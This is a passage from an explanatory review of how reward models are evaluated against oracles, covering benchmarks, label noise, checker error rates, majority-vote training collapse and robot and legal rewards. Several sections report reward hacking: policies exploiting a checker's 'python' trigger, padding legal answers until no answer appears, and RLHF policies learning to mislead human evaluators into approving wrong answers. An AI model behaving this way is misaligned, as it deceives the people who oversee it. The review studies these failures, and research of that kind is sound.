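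The sixth domain, Ties, covers prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A reward model earns credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one, and for leaving a larger gap between correct and incorrect answers than among the correct ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

### Chance levels and top scores

The table gives the best results at the dates shown. Newer models may well have passed them.

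| Test | Chance level | Top score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50% | 89.0% (ArmoRM) | mid-2024 |
| PPE, pairwise accuracy on votes | 50% | 68.6% (several language models judging together) | October 2024 |
| PPE, pairwise accuracy on checkable answers | 50% | 69% (Athene-RM-70B) | October 2024 |
| RewardBench 2 | 25% | 77.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge) | June 2025 |

By March 2025, top scores on RewardBench had reached 95% or more, which left little room to tell the best reward models apart. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, partly because its questions are harder and partly because a model must pick the right answer out of four instead of two. For example, a reward model that ranks the good answer above a bad one in 90% of pairs picks the right answer out of four 90% of the time if its mistakes all fall on the same prompts, but only 70% of the time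 if each mistake falls on a different prompt.

ArmoRM, the oracle in most of the experiments by Razin and colleagues and by Shang and colleagues, scored 66.5% on RewardBench 2. It chose the right answer on only 42% of the items with precise instructions. This weakness was common, since no dedicated reward model among the leaders scored above 45% on those items.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

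A reward model can also lose points because the reference labels are wrong. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs and 25% of the labels are randomly flipped. A perfect reward model agrees with the 750 correct labels and disagrees with the 250 flipped ones, so it scores 75%. A reward model that is right on 90% of pairs matches 675 of the correct labels and 25 of the flipped ones, for a score of 70%. In general, with a true accuracy of a and a share α of flipped labels,

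measured accuracy = a(1 − α) + (1 − a)α

When α is 25%, a ten-point difference in true accuracy becomes a five-point difference in the score. Random flips don't change which of two reward models should score higher, but telling them apart takes roughly four times as many pairs.

Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for older preference sets at 60 to 70%, because annotators disagreed with one another. Yet the best reward models in their own results averaged about 75% on the four older sets. One of these is a set of only 221 pairs that counts as much as the others, which may raise the average. But the rate at which annotators agree with each other is also not the same as the ceiling for a reward model. If each annotator independently gives the right label 75% of the time, two annotators agree on

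0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%

of pairs, while a perfect reward model matches a single annotator on 75%. By the same calculation, agreement of 60 to 70% between annotators implies a ceiling of about 72 to 82%. This assumes random errors. A reward model can learn systematic human errors, and then it can score above the ceiling without being any better.

A similar limit probably applies to PPE's votes. The best reward model agreed with 66.6% of them, and even the group of language-model judges reached only 68.6%. A low score on this kind of test therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a low score on curated pairs.

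### Relabelling HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF is a widely used public dataset of response pairs compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge each pair four times. If GPT-4 chose the same response at least three times, they kept the pair with GPT-4's label. They removed pairs with an even split, an empty response, two identical responses or a toxic preferred response.

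GPT-4 confirmed 51,714 labels in the training data and reversed 20,938, or 29% of the remaining pairs. A reward model that always agreed with GPT-4 would therefore have scored only 71% on the original labels of those pairs. In one of the helpfulness test sets, GPT-4 reversed 45% of the remaining labels, so it agreed with the original labels only slightly more often than chance.

GPT-4's verdicts are not necessarily correct. The printed instructions always put the originally preferred response first, so any tendency by GPT-4 to favour one position would affect the number of reversals. The instructions also gave helpfulness and harmlessness equal weight, whereas HH-RLHF has a separate subset for each. Some reversals may therefore reflect a change of criterion rather than an error by the original annotator.

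Cleaner labels seemed to help training. Liu and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. When they switched to the cleaned data, the average score on the mixed test set rose from −10.1 to −9.4 for Pythia-2.8B and from −9.3 to −9.0 for LLaMA-7B. The scores came from Starling-34B, a reward model that had agreed reasonably well with human ratings.

They also trained a policy with PPO on each of four reward models of about the same size, and asked people to compare its responses with the preferred ones in the dataset:

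| Reward model | Accuracy on cleaned labels | Policy wins | Policy loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46% | 51% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70% | 58% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72% | 80% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78% | 80% | 2% |

More accurate reward models produced better policies, though four models are too few to tell how strong the relationship is. Beaver-7B gave the highest rewards during training but produced the worst policy, so the size of the training reward did not indicate policy quality.

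### Human votes on the trained models

Frick and colleagues ran a larger test with nine reward models, all popular and highly ranked on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. For each prompt, the highest-ranked response became the preferred one, and a response picked at random from the ranking became the rejected one. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. They entered the nine copies in Chatbot Arena, where these and comparison models without this training received a total of 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

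The Arena score works like an Elo rating, and each has a margin of error of about ten points:

| Reward model used for training | Accuracy on PPE's checkable answers | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | – | 1178 |
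| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models, including Nemotron, by far the largest, produced no improvement over the untrained Llama. The best policy scored 38 points higher than the untrained model, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons.

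Pairwise accuracy on human votes was the best of the twelve metrics at predicting the Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. Rank correlations over the 20 language models had almost no predictive value. A reward model can rank the 20 models correctly on average while often misjudging the individual answers that training depends on.

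RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results. All nine reward models came from near the top of its ranking and differed little in score, so the correlation doesn't mean that a high RewardBench score does harm. A similar reversal appears with RewardBench 2. The two Skywork models later scored 73.1% and 75.8% on it, while ArmoRM scored 66.5%, but ArmoRM had produced the better policy in the Arena.

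With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The set-up also favoured accuracy on votes, because the test votes, many of the training prompts and the final verdicts all came from Chatbot Arena. Several members of the PPE team had built the Athene reward models that came first and second. DPO used only each reward model's ranking of the responses, so the outcome could not reflect the spread of the rewards, which matters for policy gradient.

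### Best-of-n, PPO and shared lineage

Malik and colleagues tested the same reward models on best-of-n and policy gradient. For best-of-n, they drew 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model with supervised training, and used each of 113 reward models to select one. The average RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the average result on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The factuality domain was the best single predictor. The 113 reward models ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation more likely than it would be among a few strong candidates.

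For PPO, they trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. Tulu scored 54.1 before this training, and a version that its developers had trained with DPO on similar preference data scored 60.3. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8% to 68.5% all produced policies close to the DPO version, so choosing the highest scorer in that range would have gained almost nothing. In Shang and colleagues' test of thirteen public reward models, RewardBench 2 was also a poor predictor of policy gradient results.

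Some of the top-scoring reward models produced much worse policies. When Malik and colleagues trained Tulu with reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the policies scored far lower than those trained with reward models built from Tulu itself. They conclude that the reward model and the policy should share a lineage. This lineage includes later training as well as the original pretrained model, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not close the gap. A mismatch between the reward model's training prompts and the PPO prompts also hurt the policies, though less.

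The experiment doesn't show why lineage matters. A reward model may judge text best when the text resembles what its own base model writes. Malik and colleagues found that reward models ranked outputs from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did, so lineage affects the scores. Another possible reason is a difference in reward variance.

A reward model does not always need to share a lineage with the model it trains. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the best of four reward models for Pythia-2.8B was built on Llama, though they measured success by ArmoRM's score rather than by tests of ability. Malik and colleagues considered only reward models with Tulu's tokenizer, so they did not compare more distant families.

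They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own base model, instead of downloading the finished reward model. Even with the same preference data, the base model affects the result. Reward models built on the plain Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9% on RewardBench 2, while those built on its Instruct version scored 72.8%. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) also found large differences from changing only the base model.

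### Accuracy when the inputs change

In an early study of accuracy on unfamiliar text, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, took a reward model trained on English summaries and translated the test data into French, Spanish and German:

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
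| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Changing the responses reduced accuracy more than three times as much as changing the prompts. In another test, the researchers replaced, inserted or deleted words at random. Even with completely random prompts, accuracy fell less than they expected, which suggests that the reward model judged summaries largely without reference to the source text. Translating the responses also made the reward model overconfident, because its accuracy fell faster than its confidence.

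In March 2025, *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models on versions of RewardBench altered by 28 transformations that should leave the correct ranking of responses unchanged. Some transformations added spaces around punctuation, introduced typing errors or paraphrased the text. Others were more adversarial, such as adding the comment "# bad" after each line of correct code and "# good" after each line of buggy code. All ten models lost accuracy, in some cases falling below chance. The ranking of models also changed, with the most accurate of the seven classifier-type reward models losing its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

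In RewardBench's mathematics section, every correct solution put the final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one put it under an "# Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%, so some of the original score had evidently come from recognising the format.

They then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response y and its paraphrase ỹ. If s is the human rating, the loss for each example is

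(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

where α, usually 10, sets how heavily inconsistency counts. The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way:

| RewardBench section | Standard, original inputs | Standard, altered inputs | Paraphrase-trained, original inputs | Paraphrase-trained, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
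| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The paraphrase-trained model was less accurate than the standard reward model on the original inputs in every section, but more accurate on the altered inputs in every section except Safety. It also led to better outputs, both with best-of-64 and when Wu and colleagues trained a policy on the selected responses. A language model judge preferred these outputs to the standard reward model's in up to 59% of cases, so a developer choosing by RewardBench would have picked the worse reward model.

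*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the same transformations to compare training methods for reward models built on Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

### Designing a benchmark to predict overoptimisation

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked which kinds of test pairs best predict what happens under optimisation. They worked mainly with mathematics problems, where the correct answer serves as the oracle, and tested 14 public reward models.

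For each reward model, they ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024 and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to both the oracle's score and the reward model's own. Their measure of overoptimisation is

γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the oracle's curve)

If the area under the oracle's curve is 2 and the area between the curves is 0.5, γ is 0.25. A value of 0 means the two scores rise together throughout. Lower values correlated with better results from both best-of-64 and PPO. Measuring γ takes over 500,000 reward calculations per reward model, so a small benchmark that predicted it would save a lot of computation.

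Kim and colleagues compared 16 designs for such a benchmark. For each, they calculated r², the share of the variation in γ that the benchmark score accounts for. These are six of the results, with outputs from a mathematics model called MetaMATH-Mistral-7B:

| Preferred solutions | Rejected solutions | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One, human-written | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.032 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.179 |
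| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.820 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o solution in different styles | 0.214 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.915 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.943 |

The first row is the design of RewardBench's mathematics section, whose scores were almost uninformative about overoptimisation. Its human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written versions 407, so a reward model could identify the right answer by its length, much as Wu and colleagues found with format. Kim and colleagues conclude from the comparison that good and bad solutions should differ as little as possible except in correctness, that each problem should have several of them, and that they should come from many different models. *Evaluating Robustness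 of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, earlier work from the same group, had found that comparing one correct solution with many wrong ones predicted the results of optimisation better than RewardBench did.

The last two rows use a strict score, which counts a problem as right only if every good solution outscores every bad one. With three of each, a random ranking succeeds one time in 20. Averaging over all nine pairs instead gives partial credit. The strict score predicted γ and best-of-n results better than the average did, but was less closely related to PPO results. The best-of-n result makes sense because a single bad solution with the top reward is enough to make the choice wrong.

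The three rules also held outside mathematics, though there is less evidence for this. With nine reward models and best-of-16, a benchmark built on the rules predicted coding results better than the public benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench. On safety, its rank correlation with the results was above 0.6, while RM-Bench's was strongly negative. The safety results were less stable because they relied on GPT-4o-mini to classify whether responses were refusals.

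Kim and colleagues warn against choosing the design with the highest r² for γ. One design with an r² close to 0.9 for γ had an r² of only 0.74 for PPO results, while another reached more than 0.83 for PPO. They measured γ with best-of-n, and a benchmark tuned closely to one optimisation method can become worse at predicting the results of another. With 16 designs and only 14 reward models, some of the differences between the best designs may also be due to chance.

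## Checkable tasks: following agreement with the oracle during training

A benchmark measures a reward model before it is used to train a policy, on outputs that other models wrote. On some tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, code with tests, and simulated robot control, a program can compute the oracle's score for any output. An experimenter can then keep measuring the reward model's agreement with the oracle as the policy changes. Many developers of reasoning models train on the program's score for such tasks instead of a learned reward. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

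### Mistakes in the checkers

Checkers are imperfect oracles. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors. Programs that compare final answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for example by treating 1/2 and 0.5 as different. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one such program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten but equivalent answers.

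Unit tests more often err by accepting wrong programs, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tested. For 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. Adding tests helps, but the new tests can reject correct programs. When researchers inspected programs that passed the original tests of a Python benchmark but failed an extended set, only about half were wrong. Even a formal proof checker such as Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

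### Splitting accuracy into two error rates

A false positive is a wrong output that earns the reward, and a false negative is a correct output that does not. Let FP be the share of wrong outputs that the checker or reward model accepts, FN the share of correct outputs that it rejects, and p the share of the policy's outputs that are correct. If the reward is 1 or 0, then

expected reward = p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP = FP + p(1 − FP − FN)

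If the false positive rate (FP) and false negative rate (FN) stay fixed, the policy can raise its average reward only by getting more outputs right. Errors reduce the slope of average reward against accuracy, which is 1 − FP − FN, but they reverse it only if FP and FN add up to more than 1. With an FN of 30% and an FP of 2%, the slope is 0.68.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived that, under GRPO, the average advantage of correct outputs exceeds that of wrong ones by the slope divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In their model, any positive slope eventually leads to full accuracy, and noise affects only how long that takes. They also trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python, adding artificial errors to the reward. Accuracy rose when the slope was positive and fell when it was negative.

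Noise has harmed other models more. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when rewards were flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% when none were flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although the slope was still 0.4.

Accuracy behaves differently from expected reward:

accuracy = p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)(1 − FP)

It depends on p even when both error rates are constant. The table compares two checkers with the same slope, 0.68:

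| Share of correct outputs, p | Accuracy with FN 30%, FP 2% | Rewarded outputs that are correct | Accuracy with FN 2%, FP 30% | Rewarded outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92.4% | 90% | 75.6% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 84.0% | 97% | 84.0% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 75.6% | 99% | 92.4% | 93% |

As the policy improves, the first checker's accuracy drops by almost 17 points and the second's rises by the same amount, though neither checker has changed. Accuracy falls as p rises whenever FN is larger than FP, as in one test of AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, which had an FP of 2.0% and an FN of 39.2%. Accuracy can therefore fall while training is succeeding.

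Measuring the two rates separately removes this ambiguity, and Gupta and Joshi recommend doing so on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. The rates can also drift. In one study outside reinforcement learning, a verifier without reference answers accepted 32% of a weak generator's wrong answers (its FP) but 83% of a strong one's.

### Why false positives cost more

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, compare the two kinds of error under best-of-n. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and ties are broken at random. With enough draws, at least one output will earn a 1, and the chance that the chosen output is correct approaches

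p(1 − FN) / (p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP)

which is the share of rewarded outputs that are correct. If FP is zero, this equals 1 for any FN below 100%. At p = 0.2, an FN of 30% only raises the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of success from 14 to 20. With an FP of 30% and no false negatives, the chance of success can't exceed 45%, however many outputs one draws.

The ceiling applies to best-of-n, but policy gradient raises p, so random false positives don't necessarily cap the result. Rad and colleagues compared the two kinds of error at a slope of 0.3. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. Their theory predicts that false negatives slow the final stage of training more than false positives do, because nearly all outputs are correct by then.

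False positives do much more damage when the policy can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic tasks where a faulty checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

Agrawal and colleagues focus mainly on process reward models, which score each step of a solution. These models tend to accept wrong steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading model, accepted 69.3% of wrong steps on the PRMBench benchmark. Part of the reason is that the training data contain mostly correct steps. In PRM800K, a large public dataset, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of whole solutions are, because one wrong step spoils a solution with many correct ones.

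Their method, PRISM, trains on pairs of possible next steps for the same partial solution, using the Bradley-Terry loss. To get harder examples without new labels, it uses a later step from the same solution as a wrong next step, since that step would come too early. This lowered FP on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1% and raised FN from 4.3% to 12.7%. The reported precision implies that about 86% of the benchmark's steps are correct, so overall accuracy fell by about four points to 82%, below the roughly 86% that a model would score by accepting every step. But the slope rose from 0.26 to 0.40, and PRISM gave better results in best-of-n and guided search, where the reward model chooses which partial solutions to extend.

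There is little evidence from policy training. Agrawal and colleagues trained one 1.5-billion-parameter policy on each reward model. The policy trained with PRISM scored 42.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 31.2% for the baseline, but it did slightly worse on two of the other five tests. Gupta and Joshi list another experiment by Agrawal in which training on a process reward model cut a policy's GSM8K score from 71.11% to 31.16%, which rounds to the baseline's score here. If both figures come from the same run, PRISM reduced the damage from training on a process reward model but did not prevent it.

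### Rewards from majority votes

Some researchers train on problems without using reference answers. *TTRL* (2025) introduced a method in which the policy answers each problem several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every output that matches it receives a reward of 1. An experimenter who has the reference answers but keeps them out of training can use them as the oracle throughout.

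He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, use two measures. Label accuracy is the share of problems whose majority answer is correct. Reward accuracy compares the rewards output by output:

reward accuracy = (number of outputs whose majority reward equals their oracle reward) / (number of outputs)

Suppose the correct answer is 15 and the policy answers 12, 12, 12, 15, 9, 20, 31 and 44. The majority label is 12, so label accuracy on this problem is zero. The three 12s are false positives and the 15 is a false negative. The other four answers, which TTRL calls "lucky hits", are wrong and correctly receive no reward, so reward accuracy is 50%. The false negative rate is 100% and the false positive rate is 3/7, so the slope is −0.43 and training pushes the policy away from the right answer.

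Reward accuracy can therefore be high even when most labels are wrong. When *TTRL* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2024 competition, 37% of the majority labels and 92% of the rewards were correct at the start. *TR-ICRL* (2026) reports a similar gap on the same problems, with 16.6% of labels and 71.7% of rewards correct.

The 92% is only about five points higher than the agreement a reward of zero for every output would have achieved. The model initially solved about 13% of its attempts, so that constant reward would have matched the oracle about 87% of the time. *TTRL* notes that a weaker model can have higher reward accuracy because its mistakes are more frequent and more scattered.

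Reward accuracy also changes as the policy becomes more consistent. If all eight answers in the example were 12, it would fall from 50% to zero, even though the label would be no worse. Once the policy always gives the same answer to each problem, every output earns a reward of 1, and reward accuracy equals the share of correct outputs.

### When majority-vote training collapses

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They used eight outputs per problem and no KL penalty. At first, training on majority-vote answers matched or beat training on the reference answers in three competition tests. Later, the majority reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test scores fell, which is the pattern of overoptimisation. Gupta and Joshi cite one run in which reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps.

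The training settings strongly affected the timing:

| Setting | When training collapsed |
|---|---|
| Most stable combination of settings | around 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data |
| 8 outputs per problem | not within one pass |
| 16 outputs per problem | within 220 steps |
| 32 outputs per problem | within 180 steps |
| Mini-batches of one | within 20 steps |

A light KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps, and more votes made things worse. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of wrong labels: the policy's most likely answer may be wrong, or a small sample may miss the most likely answer by chance. More votes reduce only the chance errors. He and colleagues add that more votes also strengthen the push towards the majority answer, whether or not it is right.

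In their theory, with a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for a fixed majority label multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(1/β). At β = 1, an answer with a 40% share would rise to 64% in one round and 83% in the next. If the majority answer never changes, the policy ends up always giving it.

This explains why wrong answers persist but not how far reward accuracy can fall. He and colleagues define the "Model Collapse Step" as the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. If every problem kept its initial majority answer, reward accuracy would settle at the initial label accuracy. A drop below 1% means the majority answer has changed from right to wrong on many problems, which the theorem assumes does not happen. These changes probably occur because updates on some problems affect the policy's answers to others.

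Their experiments with smaller datasets fit this explanation. Over 600 steps, training collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. With 32 problems, the policy moved only 0.057 nats from its starting point, about half as far as with 512. Another run used 32 problems on which the initial majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority labels were correct, yet the policy's scores on two competition tests had improved.

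He and colleagues also found that the later a model collapsed, the more it gained from ordinary training on reference answers. They tested seven models, which collapsed after 14 to 195 steps in the fastest set-up. They propose the collapse step as a low-compute way to choose a base model. Computing reward accuracy requires reference answers, although they describe the method as needing none.

A drop in reward accuracy can be temporary. In Countdown, a number puzzle, the policy tried to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, then judged its own solutions. Reward accuracy fell around step 200, as the policy began to exploit its own judgements, then recovered and settled above 50%. The oracle reward rose throughout.

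Averages can also hide losses on individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how often each problem's majority label changes, because a falling rate signals that an answer is about to lock in. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, its three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it on only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

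### Robot rewards that confuse the object

A simulator can also show which kinds of failure a reward model rewards. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied Robometer, a reward model that estimates from eight camera frames the probability that a robot has completed its task. The robot had to open the middle drawer. The oracle was the simulator's record of which drawer had moved, and Robometer had no access to that record.

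The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues trained it with PPO, in five runs on each reward, and tested every policy on 512 starting positions. The table gives the average change in percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

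A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. Robometer's overall accuracy would not have looked worrying either. On the starting policy's attempts, its AUC was 0.850 for separating successes from all failures, but only 0.539 for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures. The overall AUC is an average weighted by how common each failure type is, and wrong-drawer attempts made up only about 17% of failures. Even if Robometer had scored all of them above every success, the overall AUC would still have been about 0.76.

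The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty explains why successes and wrong-drawer attempts both became more common. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the policy's overall average. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, while the overall average was only 0.32 because most attempts achieved little and scored low. Training could therefore make wrong-drawer attempts more common even though Robometer scored them slightly below successes.

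Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that can be run before training. They collect the starting policy's attempts, label them, and compare the average reward of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts those failures could replace. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The policy chose a cube by its position, so the check compared wrong-object stacks with correct ones. It predicted trouble in one of three arrangements, and training there raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two, they fell from 18% to zero. The check's predictions held in all nine of the paper's main comparisons, and seven of those predictions were made before training.

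They also found a repair that needs no labels. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object not mentioned in the instruction to its original place and renders the frames again for Robometer to score, so opening the wrong drawer earns little reward. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9.

The effect also appeared on a physical robot, with 120 trials per condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, policies trained on Robometer in 24.2%, and policies trained on task completion in 10.0%. The study covers only two tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward. The interval for the difference on the physical robot is wide, from about 4 to 25 percentage points.

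### Legal answers that never arrive

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question from LegalBench, a public benchmark. The reward was a hand-written formula rather than a learned model. It added up the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the text, each measured relative to the original model's outputs. The reference answers served as the oracle for correctness but did not affect training.

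Over 476 GRPO steps, the average reward climbed from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Most of the trained model's outputs contained no answer. The share with a properly formatted answer line dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%. The instructions put that line at the end, and outputs were limited to 256 tokens. Because the reward favoured length, the policy used up the limit before it reached an answer.

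Sahoo and Shenk cannot tell whether the model had learned to avoid giving a definite answer or had reached the length limit before it could give one. Testing it with a higher limit would help distinguish these explanations. The model got 65.7% of the roughly 35 questions it did answer right, compared with 55.6% before training, but that is too few answers to show whether its legal reasoning had changed. The study used one model and one random seed.

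The oracle score tracked during training barely reflected the collapse. It gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, so a model that guessed and a model that never answered would both average zero. On this scale, the test results amount to a fall from about 0.10 to 0.03, even though the share of questions answered correctly fell by 43 points.

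## Human judges as the oracle: when the reference departs from the intention

A program can check a mathematics answer or record which drawer a robot opened, but no such program exists for most requests to a language model, so the oracle is a person's judgement. A reward model's agreement with that person shows that the model has captured what people want only to the extent that the judgement reflects what they want. Human judges make mistakes, as the toxicity classifier did, and have tastes they might not defend on reflection.

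### Random and systematic mistakes

For yes-or-no judgements, the bounds from the toxicity experiments also apply. If a reward model matches the judges on 90% of outputs, and the judges match the intended standard on 80%, the reward model matches the intended standard on 70% to 90%. If it matches the judges on every output, it matches the intended standard on exactly 80%. Raising agreement with the judges from 90% to 100% can therefore lower agreement with the intended standard by ten points.

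A reward model that gets better at predicting judges' choices can learn their systematic mistakes, but it does not repeat their random ones on new outputs. Suppose judges choose the wrong answer in 20 of 100 pairs because it sounds more confident. A reward model that always picks the factually correct answer matches 80 of their choices. One that has learned the judges' preference for confidence matches all 100 and is wrong about the facts in 20. A developer who selects the model with the higher agreement would pick the second, and training a policy on it would make confident wrong answers more common.

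### Approval and correctness on two tasks

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this gap on two tasks where they could also compute correctness. The first used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. A policy based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Several readers without a time limit had established the right answer. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A policy based on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote a Python program for each problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests, of which there were 34 on average.

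The policies were trained with PPO on three rewards, two for reading and one for programming. One reading reward came from a model trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments for the same kind of question, and the other came from a more general model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. Programming had too few human evaluations to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

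This programming reward correlated with human evaluations at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one human and another. True correctness correlated with them at only 0.49. A developer who compared rewards by their agreement with these people would have preferred the two easy tests to the full set.

The experimenters then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question with the passage in front of them, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own. They had already dismissed applicants who were careless or agreed with everything. The evaluators judged 250 problems per setting without knowing whether an output came from before or after training, and earned more for correct verdicts. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs they approved, on problems that both policies got wrong:

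| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance, and false approvals explain only part of that. If about half the answers were correct throughout, the changes in approval and error imply that evaluators also rejected about ten percentage points more of the correct answers, so the arguments had become a worse guide to correct and incorrect answers alike.

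Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the policy's training, so a few gullible evaluators do not account for the result. The evaluators also did not try less hard. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training).

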